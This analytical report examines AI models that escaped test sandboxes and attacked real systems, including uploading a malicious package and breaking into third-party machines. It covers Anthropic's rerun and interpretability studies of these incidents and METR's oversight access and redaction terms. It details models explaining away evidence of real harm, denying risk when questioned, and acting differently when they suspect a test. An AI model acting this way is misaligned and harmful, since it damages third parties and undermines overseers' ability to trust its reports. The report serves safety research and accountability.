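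The diagnosis differs by model. Mythos 5 dismissed strong evidence that it was on the real internet. Opus 4.7 accepted that its target was real but assumed without checking that it had permission to attack. The research model tried seriously to find out whether the internet was real, then drew the wrong conclusion from evidence that mostly pointed the other way. In July, Anthropic listed this model's decision to stop among its reasons for "cautious optimism" that tighter controls and further alignment work could overcome this kind of risk. The later experiments suggested that the model may have stopped partly by luck.

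Anthropic changed its view of how much the models had contributed once the connection was open, but it still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. It also found no evidence that the models had pursued goals of their own, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done.

Under the new diagnosis, Anthropic had to examine its training as well as the test setup, because a model that explains away evidence in a test could do so in other settings too. If the models had simply believed a false statement, accurate instructions and a sealed sandbox would have solved most of the problem. Anthropic did introduce such measures. For example, it now asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", since an instruction still applies if the connection turns out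 to be open.

That examination led Anthropic to disclose in the September post that it had trained two versions of Mythos 5. It trained the first partly on tasks meant to teach the model appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. Anthropic left these tasks out of the second version's training, partly because there was weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the range Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

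Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving out the tasks was a mistake, and thinks it probably contributed to Mythos 5 being unusually misaligned. It did not find a single root cause of the biased reasoning. The July account contained nothing to suggest that a choice about the model's training had played a part.

### Speed and accuracy

Anthropic attributes its July error to making strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The models had regularly called the internet a simulation in their chains of thought, and Anthropic had taken this as evidence that they believed it. Anthropic says it limited its early analysis because it wanted to disclose the incidents promptly, and it gives a similar reason for the incomplete search.

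Anthropic faced a trade-off between publishing quickly and waiting for the full assessment. It published six days after finding the first three incidents. Waiting would have delayed public disclosure by almost six weeks. It would also have delayed the warning to other developers, some of whom might have been running tests with the same kind of fault. In its July post, Anthropic urged them to check.

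However, the need for speed does not explain why Anthropic stated its diagnosis so firmly. It could have reported what the models did and left open why. It was similarly cautious when it compared the three models in the same post, warning that three isolated incidents were too few to support firm conclusions.

Anthropic already had reasons to distrust a model's account of its own beliefs. In September it cited tests from the Mythos 5 system card, the document published with the model, as evidence that models do not always write down everything they are thinking. In its August post, Anthropic reported that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of its training runs, which can teach a model to hide its reasoning. It did not say whether any of the models in the incidents had been trained this way.

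Most of the July errors and omissions made Anthropic look better. In the post, Anthropic left out one incident and the deleted account, blamed the test setup more than the models, and was encouraged by a decision to stop that may have been partly luck. These problems may not have been deliberate. Anthropic missed the incident because of a flawed search, for example, and it corrected the post itself. The two mistakes it corrected on September 10 had made the incidents look worse. It had overstated how long the package was online and had written that the research model broke into several systems near its target, when the model had tried several but got into only one.

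An early explanation can also be repeated after it has been corrected. The Next Web's article came out after the September post and accurately described both biased reasoning and recklessness, but it still told readers that the test environment had "lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it".

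## What re-running the models from their transcripts showed

Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation during the run in which it uploaded a malicious package. Anthropic could not tell from the transcript whether the model believed this or was using it as an excuse. To find out, researchers at Anthropic put the model back into the same situation, changed one thing and watched what it did. They ran such experiments on Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and the internal research model, but not on the early version of Opus 4.6.

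### How a rerun works

1. The researchers cut the transcript just before an action they want to explain. For Mythos 5, one cut came at action 67 of 1,881, when the model was about to commit to uploading the package.
2. They edit the text before the cut, for example by adding a genuine-looking security certificate to a tool's output. Or they leave the text alone and add a message that asks the model a question.
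3. They run the model many times from that point, for one turn or several. In the longer runs, another Claude model makes up the tool outputs.
4. A language model grades each run, for instance on whether the model still went ahead. The researchers compare the result with runs from the unedited transcript.

Each re-run has to be repeated because a model can respond differently each time. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single chain of thought is too small a sample to show what caused a decision. When they resampled scenarios in which models blackmail people, they found that sentences about self-preservation had little effect on the blackmail.

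Each edit tests a prediction. For example, if Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought the internet was fake, good evidence that the internet was real should have stopped it.

### Mythos 5 and the signs of a real internet

The researchers first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence at all. They showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the run, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so in only three cases, which Anthropic puts at 1% of actions. It had treated the output as part of the simulation in 72% and ignored the question in 27%. (Three out of 1,881 would be 0.2%, so these percentages presumably cover only some of the actions.)

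The comparison probably overstates the bias. The copies were answering a direct question, while the original model was working on a task and had no particular reason to comment on whether each output was real. The copies also hadn't read the false instruction that there was no internet access.

A second experiment avoids part of this problem because the model kept its full context. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it chose the upload plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. By action 250 the figure had dropped to about 15%, and it was close to zero when the model published the package at around action 1,400. The model had seen much more of the real internet by then, which should have made it less sure that it was in a simulation.

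The researchers then added signs that the network was real, or that it was fake, just before actions 58 and 67. At action 67, signs of a real network raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of runs, whichever signs it saw. At action 58, before it had done anything harmful, it did so in 74% to 89% of runs in every condition. In one rerun, the model wrote "or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless".

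That remark could mean that the model didn't care whether the target was real, or that it still thought a simulation likely enough to continue. In the second case, the edits hadn't fully removed the belief they were meant to remove, which *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes as a common error in such experiments. Another measurement gives this second reading some support. When the researchers asked the model at the end of the reruns whether its actions might affect real people or systems, it said they would or might in 17% of runs with signs of a real network and 10% of runs without them, though the error bars overlap.

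A blunter edit did work. The researchers added a line to a tool's output stating that the host was live on the public internet and not an emulation. After that, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. The model was therefore not completely indifferent to whether the host was real. However, real servers don't normally come with such a notice, so an agent that needs one is still dangerous.

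The researchers also suspected that Mythos 5 continued partly because it had already started. They inserted a message saying that only the hosts, services and accounts named in the task were in scope, and varied how many turns the model took after reading it.

| Turns between the reminder and the action | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

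Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. It tested gaps of only three turns. If a rule's effect keeps weakening over longer gaps, a rule given at the start of a task could have little effect a thousand actions later.

The model contradicted itself when questioned. When it acknowledged some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It then reversed its answer and denied any risk in 56% of these cases, and it stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. It also acknowledged harm more often when the researchers described its answer as a private note that its operators would not read (27% against 13%).

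### Opus 4.7 and permission

When asked, Opus 4.7 stated in 89% of its answers that it was attacking a real company, and in 75% that it had authorisation. Because the model already identified the company as real, the researchers expected further proof of this to make no difference. They tested adding such proof, alongside two edits about permission.

| Added to the transcript | Only read public pages or user data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass a login |
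|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 21% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 50% | 17% |
| A banner on the company's system forbidding access | 21% | 2% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

The published percentages are consistent with batches of 48 runs. With so few runs, the small differences between the first two rows mean little, but the effect of the banner is much too large to be chance.

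Opus 4.7 could also recognize that it lacked permission. When the researchers asked who had granted permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model acknowledged every time that it did not. But it raised ownership or permission unprompted in only 1.5% of reruns. Clear limits in the instructions might therefore have prevented this attack. They would be less reliable for Mythos 5, since a few turns of its own work could override a reminder.

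### The research model's lucky stop

The internal research model ended its attack when it recognised a real company's name. When the researchers restarted it from that point and let it take up to ten actions, it ended the attack in only 5.5% of runs.

The name did matter. When the researchers replaced it with a fictitious one, the model never backed off. They also wrote the start of the model's next thought themselves. The model backed off every time if the inserted sentence said that the situation was real, and never if it said that the situation was simulated. A neutral sentence raised the rate from 5.5% to 14%, which suggests that inserting any text at all can change the result.

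A model with a low chance of stopping at one point might still stop later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each further stretch of ten actions, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. But if a model that continues once tends to continue again, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

The model's mistaken conclusion that the internet was a replica was more typical, recurring in 75% of reruns of that stage. When the researchers showed it only unambiguous evidence that its surroundings were real, it left the real targets alone but always started looking for other targets that might be simulated.

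The most useful result for test designers is that giving the model a working way to quit from the start could have prevented the break-in. The researchers changed the instructions so that the model could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. When they restarted it from the moment its target went down, it quit within four turns every time. When they restarted it from the later point at which it had debated whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns in 40% of runs.

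Every time the researchers asked, the model also acknowledged, at least partly, that its reasoning had been biased. But in the example Anthropic published, the question described the bias and then asked whether it was one, so the model may simply have been agreeing.

### Newer models and a rebuilt scenario

Anthropic also gave newer models the original transcripts, cut off just before a harmful step. Mythos 5.1 declined to take the step in roughly 75–85% of runs on each of the three transcripts, while Mythos 5 declined in about 23% of runs on its own transcript. Opus 5 always declined on the Mythos 5 transcript but almost never on the research model's.

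In these reruns, the newer models were continuing another model's work, and for only one turn. A model that refuses to continue another model's attack might still start one itself. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related experiment with synthetic transcripts of misbehaving AI models. Recent models refused to continue the misbehaviour much more often than older ones, but they rarely pointed out that the earlier actions were wrong.

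Anthropic therefore rebuilt the situation from the beginning, with a capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. An AI auditor simulated the internet. The researchers counted runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so 82% of the time, Opus 5 31% and Mythos 5.1 33%.

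The newer models look much better than Mythos 5, but no better than most of the models before it. Opus 4.6 scored 21%, Opus 4.7 22% and Sonnet 4.6 27%. Of these earlier models, only Opus 4.8 did worse than the newer ones, at 39%. Most of the apparent progress therefore comes from comparing the newer models with Mythos 5, which did unusually badly.

The 82% also doesn't predict behaviour in other tests, because the auditor tries to provoke misbehaviour. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, which had a real internet connection, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The two figures can't be compared directly because the tasks and definitions differ.

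A second scenario used ordinary coding and data tasks that the model couldn't finish without crossing a sandbox boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic's chart shows a higher rate, 70%, for the older Sonnet 4.6, although Anthropic describes Mythos 5 in the caption as the model most likely to do this.

Anthropic's third scenario was a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of its eight production models carried out the attack, but a variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks did in 38% of runs. This result supports the idea that rewarding cheating can lead to such attacks, but it doesn't confirm that this happened in OpenAI's research model, which nobody outside OpenAI has been able to run.

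### When the model suspects a test

In every harmful run of the rebuilt capture-the-flag scenario, the model expressed the belief that something was fake. Mythos 5 usually treated the whole environment as simulated, but in 24% of its harmful runs it accepted that the infrastructure was real and dismissed the people as bots or actors. Unlike in the original incident, the model was right that something was fake, because the rebuilt scenario was a simulation. It is hard to fault a model for recognizing a simulation, so the rebuilt scenario can't show how carefully the model would treat real people.

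The UK AI Security Institute had the same problem when it investigated its own incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute's researchers edited the summary that replaces older parts of a long transcript. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools.

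After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. Even after the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples. The model's answers showed that it had understood the information, so a remaining belief that it was in a simulation explains these results less well than it explains Anthropic's. It may have reasoned differently when working than when answering questions, though.

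The wording of the question affected this result too. When the researchers asked whether the attack would harm real people, six of the seven models they tested often attacked despite answering yes. Only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions when asked just whether the maintainer was real.

Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of these reruns because it recognised the simulation too often. They think Opus 5.5 may have done well partly because it suspected that its alignment was being tested. Similar suspicion may have made Mythos 5.2 look safer. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model was less prone to escape in controlled tests. However, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of the model's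 audit transcripts, Anthropic's own analysis linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. Anthropic gave little indication of how this had changed the model's behaviour.

The institute's researchers recommend counting bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model wrote that nothing in it was real. That seems sensible, since Mythos 5 also wrote that nothing was real during the summer's incidents, when it was on the real internet.

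### How much the numbers can bear

Anthropic relied heavily on language models to grade the results and could not check every grade by hand. It is most confident in comparisons between edited and unedited runs, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will probably skew both in the same way. By that standard, the drop from 90% to 40% in the reminder experiment is stronger evidence than the 82% result in the rebuilt scenario.

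The starting rates varied between experiments. Re-run from action 67 of the same transcript, Mythos 5 went ahead in about 77% of runs in the comparison with newer models, but acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of runs in the experiment with signs of a real network. The two experiments presumably defined going ahead differently.

Another weakness is that the tool outputs are simulated, and the agent may recognise them as fake. An agent restarted halfway can also see its earlier misconduct, so it may continue mainly because it has already started. The rebuilt scenario removes that problem, but its environment is less realistic.

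Macar and colleagues found that artificial edits to a model's reasoning affected its decisions less, and less consistently, than resampling until the model itself wrote a sentence of the desired kind. But *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that when researchers combined one decision's prompt with most of the reasoning from another, the model's preferred action matched the borrowed reasoning in 69% of 396 cases. Reasoning text can evidently steer an agent. The sentence that stopped Anthropic's research model every time therefore shows how such a thought would affect the model, but not how likely the model was to have it.

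### Looking inside the model

Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity with two tools. A natural language autoencoder turns that activity into a paragraph of text. The template lens measures how closely the models' activity resembles the activity that normally comes before a particular word.

Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's text indicated that the environment was real. The template lens found traces of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences about a simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar text. Both results may reflect doubts that the model didn't write down.

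Neither result is strong, because the autoencoder can make things up and the difference between 11.6% and 8.2% is small. Anthropic also found signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless, but the autoencoder's phrase "building a justification for continuing" may just describe what the model was openly writing. The research model showed such signs in 10 of 210 answers in which it argued for continuing and no reliable ones when it chose to stop. This difference may also just reflect what the model was writing, since a model that stops has nothing to justify.

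*To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, from Redwood Research, argues that evidence from a model's internals alone is unlikely to convince many people. Anthropic's researchers were also cautious about this kind of evidence. They placed most trust in the chain of thought and the answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That ranking is slightly odd, because the July mistake came from believing the chain of thought. Resampling at least doesn't depend on the model's account of itself.

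### What an outsider needs to repeat this

Anthropic published the full Mythos 5 transcript so that others could build on its analysis, but most readers can't rerun the model from it. Mythos 5 was never publicly released, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organisations can apply for access to Mythos models for cybersecurity or biomedical work. The public Fable models are the same underlying models with extra safeguards. When Anthropic tested Fable 5's safeguards on the incident transcripts, the safeguards triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, long before the model reached the internet.

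A researcher who re-runs a model from a transcript might get answers from a different model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, when Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request in Anthropic's coding tool, Opus 4.8 answered instead. The tool recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model they had tested.

An investigator with access to Mythos still needs the exact version. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, and the fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6 that may differ from the released one. Inconsistent names can also make it hard to tell which model an evaluator tested. METR (2026) tested an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 that appears in another METR report as "Model 3 Early". A developer that wants others to repeat its experiments has to keep the old snapshot under one permanent identifier.

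The investigator also needs everything that was in the model's context at the point where the transcript was cut, including its instructions, hidden reasoning and any summaries that had replaced earlier text. Summaries can matter a lot. In the Mythos 5 run, the share of answers acknowledging real-world impact rose from near zero to about 40% after the second summary.

Small experiments are affordable. Suppose the model reads 200,000 tokens on each turn. At the Mythos 5.2 price of $8 per million input tokens, 100 runs of five turns would cost about $800, not counting outputs, graders or any discount for repeated text. On the same assumptions, repeating all 1,881 actions would cost about $3,000 per run, or $450,000 for 150 runs. That is slightly more than the estimated $400,000 of free model use in the METR and Redwood investigation at OpenAI.

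Finally, the investigator needs a way to confirm which model is answering. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) studies how to identify the base model behind a chatbot without access to its weights, in order to trace scams. Identifying the base model may not be enough to distinguish two snapshots of it. A simple check is to rerun the unedited transcript and compare the results with the developer's. Mythos 5 declined the step at action 67 in about 23% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, so 100 runs would easily tell them apart. The two versions of Mythos 5 might behave too similarly for this check to work, in which case the investigator would need the developer's server records.

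The UK institute's researchers had most of these things. They had unredacted transcripts, full chains of thought and models without their cybersecurity safeguards, and they exchanged findings with Anthropic during the investigation. They are now sharing the transcripts and relevant access with METR for a separate review.

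## Anthropic's access agreements with METR and its right to redact

On September 9, Anthropic announced that METR would independently investigate all four of its break-ins. Anthropic had by then changed its explanation of them, so METR would have the new explanation to check as well as the events themselves.

Under the terms Anthropic has made public, METR gets "wide-ranging access", including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks. Both sides must agree to any extension, although Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

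This is a better starting point than the investigators had at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and excluded the question of whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. With transcripts from other periods, METR can look for milder versions of the same behaviour and work out when they first appeared. The permission for employees also matters, because someone who has promised to keep training methods secret could otherwise say very little about how a model might have learned to be reckless. But Anthropic did not say that employees must answer METR's questions.

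METR could add the most on the January case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's machine. By September, Anthropic had made only a preliminary assessment of this case. It had also trained that version on a significantly different mix of tasks from its newer models, so Anthropic's conclusions about the other three cases may not apply to this one.

Anthropic did not say in its announcement which questions METR would answer or what Anthropic could remove from METR's report. The best available guide to these terms is how Anthropic treated METR's other work that autumn.

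### No report by early December

METR appears not to have published its findings by December 5. METR's front page that day featured the investigation at OpenAI and a November assessment of Anthropic's research, but nothing on Anthropic's incidents. The site's list of updates in late November contains no such report either, though this is weaker evidence because the list also omits the OpenAI investigation.

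An eight-week period starting on September 9 would have ended on November 4. Anthropic gave no publication date when it announced the agreement. Anthropic and METR may have extended the agreement, or METR may have finished investigating and still be writing or waiting for Anthropic to review the text.

The OpenAI investigation took four weeks from agreement to publication, while more than twelve weeks have passed since Anthropic's announcement. The longer wait is not necessarily a bad sign, since METR wrote in July that a full investigation would take weeks or months, and this one involves four models and incidents spread over half a year. METR was also busy between mid-September and early November, when it published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, two reviews of Anthropic's August Risk Report, the results of its tests of OpenAI's monitoring, and the assessment of Anthropic's research.

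Still, the delay means that for three months the public has had only Anthropic's explanation of why its models attacked these organisations. Anthropic has released newer models in the meantime. If METR finds a cause in the training, that finding would have been more useful before those releases.

### The October terms

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes his proposal that every frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to evaluators who work inside it. These evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step whether or not other companies followed.

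On October 15, Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work on this basis. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives most of the terms. The Chinese report *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (IT之家, 2026) adds that Anthropic does not pay METR for the work.

| Question | Terms announced in October |
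|---|---|
| Who does the work? | Six METR staff, with laptops and office space from Anthropic |
| What can they see? | Internal tools and systems, at roughly the level of Anthropic's own risk assessment team |
| Whom can they talk to? | Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks |
| Can Anthropic block publication? | No |
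| What can Anthropic remove? | Information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture |
| What can METR say about the removals? | It can describe them and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it does not reveal the removed information |

METR had published its own approach to risk assessment a day earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains at the start that, under this approach, METR may always disclose whether the company used its right to redact and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on redacted information.

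These rights are a clear improvement on the arrangement for the *Frontier Risk Report* in May, which let companies withdraw silently.

At OpenAI, the investigators could request data but could not search the company's systems, so they had to know what to ask for. A METR employee with an Anthropic laptop can come across a problem that nobody had thought to mention. According to Сизов, METR may publish about incidents as well as risks and company practices, so it could in principle be the first to report a new incident.

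Anthropic's staff missed the January break-in for about seven months, despite having full access to the transcript, because nobody had looked in the right place. Six outside reviewers would not necessarily have found it sooner. Their main advantages are that they have less reason to assume everything is fine and that Anthropic cannot stop them from publishing what they find.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The access is similar, but bank examiners report to an authority that can act on findings the public never sees. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, so it has to persuade the company or publish its findings. Redactions therefore weaken METR much more than they would weaken a bank regulator.

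Anthropic says it is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. If several evaluators could see the same material, they could check one another's interpretation of evidence that the public can't see. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A second evaluator can repeat a test only if the first is free to describe it in enough detail.

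OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported Amodei's idea in September, but OpenAI had not published any plan to bring in evaluators when Anthropic announced its METR team a month later, according to IT之家. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

### A veto that Anthropic did not use

Five days after the announcement, METR released a review that the new terms did not cover. It examined the section of Anthropic's August Risk Report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. The reviewers had started under an older arrangement that let Anthropic block publication or redact any part of the text.

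Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing the text. They did make minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback, mostly to wording and clarity.

This is mildly reassuring, but it is probably weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a more sensitive report. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the Risk Report. Reviewers who have read only one document have little confidential information to disclose. Even an unused veto can also affect a text, because the writers know that a harsh passage could put the whole publication at risk.

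### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR had far better access for its November 5 assessment, and the outcome was very different. The assessment covered how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, so it does not explain any of the break-ins, but it shows what Anthropic removes when an evaluator has seen a great deal.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 with the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff, or roughly 28 person-weeks. The team held about fifteen interviews, compared with only one in METR's 2025 review, and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR described its access to internal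 data as "unprecedented".

METR could freely publish its main conclusion that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. But METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Bot Mutiny lists the kinds of material involved: important intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR included a table of what it could and could not discuss, and said that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

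Anthropic could remove so much because it had the right to redact any non-public information. This right was much broader than the categories it had announced three weeks earlier. METR had begun the assessment in August, so older terms presumably still applied.

In September, Anthropic and METR agreed on an investigation into the break-ins. Unless they have since updated that agreement, Anthropic may have an equally broad right to redact the incident report.

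| METR's work at Anthropic | Access | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Incident investigation, agreed by September 9 | Transcripts, including from outside the incident dates, and staff | Not announced with the agreement |
| Review published October 20 | The internal Risk Report only | Could veto publication and redact anything |
| Assessment published November 5 | Internal data and about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks | Could redact any non-public information |
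| Team announced October 15 | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment team | No veto, and redaction only in categories agreed in advance |

Anthropic had the most power over the text of the October review but removed nothing from it, while it removed most of the key evidence from the November assessment. What METR had seen evidently affected the redactions more than the wording of the contract did. It is unclear how different the November assessment would have been under the October terms. The categories Sizov mentions do not obviously cover forecasts or estimates of research progress, but the categories are only examples, and Anthropic stresses in its announcement that details of computing power and training are commercially sensitive.

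Anthropic also narrowed the November project while it was under way. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check before METR had reached any conclusion.

This kind of limit is harder for readers to notice than a redaction, because there is no finding to remove. METR disclosed the change, but its two guaranteed disclosure rights cover only redacted information. In an incident investigation, a developer could similarly share training records and then withdraw them before the investigators had worked out what the records showed.

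### What readers cannot check

METR complains that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Readers need that judgement because the published estimates vary with the choice of method and data. METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's main benchmark index have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

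From these numbers alone, a reader could reasonably conclude that the pace of progress had doubled or that it had risen only modestly. METR settled on about double, though it would not be surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3. Since METR found the redacted material more informative than most of what it could publish, its judgement presumably depends partly on evidence that readers can't see. Readers have even less evidence for METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, because the assessment does not break this figure down by stage of training.

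METR says much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to put it together. Chan and Huamani mention disagreements within METR's own team. This ambiguity makes additional readers more useful, since another expert might have noticed an explanation that METR had missed or given too little weight.

Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation at OpenAI, had warned of this problem in a September essay written in a personal capacity. Cotra argued that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on "opaque judgment". A standard needs a shared record of which evidence led to which conclusion and whether the conclusion turned out to be right. The November assessment gives later researchers METR's conclusion but often not the evidence behind it.

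Redaction would probably affect the account of the break-ins less than it affected the research assessment. Anthropic has already published the full transcript of the malicious-package case, so outsiders can compare METR's account of that agent's behaviour with the original. But developers guard the details of training closely, so the incident report could be detailed about what the agents did and much vaguer about how they came to behave that way.

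### Anthropic's reason for the redactions

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A safety argument for this is that if AI is improving too quickly for safety research to keep up, as Amodei argued in September, publishing information that speeds up AI development would make the problem worse. Competitors could learn which approach to copy from an estimate of how much a company has gained from it, even without technical details.

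However, the same information is worth a lot of money. Anthropic was then preparing to go public at an expected valuation of more than $2 trillion, according to IT之家. A company that wanted only to protect its commercial lead would probably make many of the same redactions as one that wanted only to avoid speeding up the race, so outsiders can't tell which motive decided a particular case.

A third possible motive is embarrassment, but the evidence on this favours Anthropic. The public version of its August Risk Report acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR was able to compare this with the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible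 we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public wording was therefore accurate on that measure, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. According to Chan and Huamani, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

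In a companion review published the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low. But METR thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic had the right to redact these passages because the report was private, but it did not. They showed readers that the company had been more confident in public than in private, so it would have had good reason to redact them if it had mainly wanted to avoid looking bad. Only someone with access to both versions could have told readers about the difference, so METR's work was useful even though so much of the evidence is missing.

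### METR's independence

Anthropic says evaluators must be independent, meaning they should not own shares in the company or depend on it for money or for their operations. METR meets the financial part of this test because it accepts no payment from Anthropic, though it does accept free use of the company's models.

The operational part is more doubtful because METR needs Anthropic's permission to do this work. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It criticised them anyway, which is some evidence of independence, but readers can't know what other criticisms, if any, it withheld to protect that access.

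Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is too small and too close to the company, and because Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has. The essay cites METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. METR also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some staff from AI labs. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest.

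A similar conflict arose in the November assessment. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the same conflict review that person's work. These precautions were sensible, but such conflicts are likely to recur because frontier AI companies often want to hire the people qualified to assess them.

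Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the October terms, which removed the veto he had criticized. His objection about revocable authority still applies, since METR is still at Anthropic by invitation. Critics quoted by IT之家 raise a similar concern about conflicts of interest, citing problems in the auditing industry, and want stronger government regulation.

The conflicts of interest Gyges describes would matter less if outsiders could check METR's evidence. When most of the important data is missing, the author's independence is one of the few things a reader can use to judge the conclusion.

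### The UK committee's request

On November 27, Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the complete text of METR's November assessment. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Byrne gave the company one week to provide it or explain each redaction.

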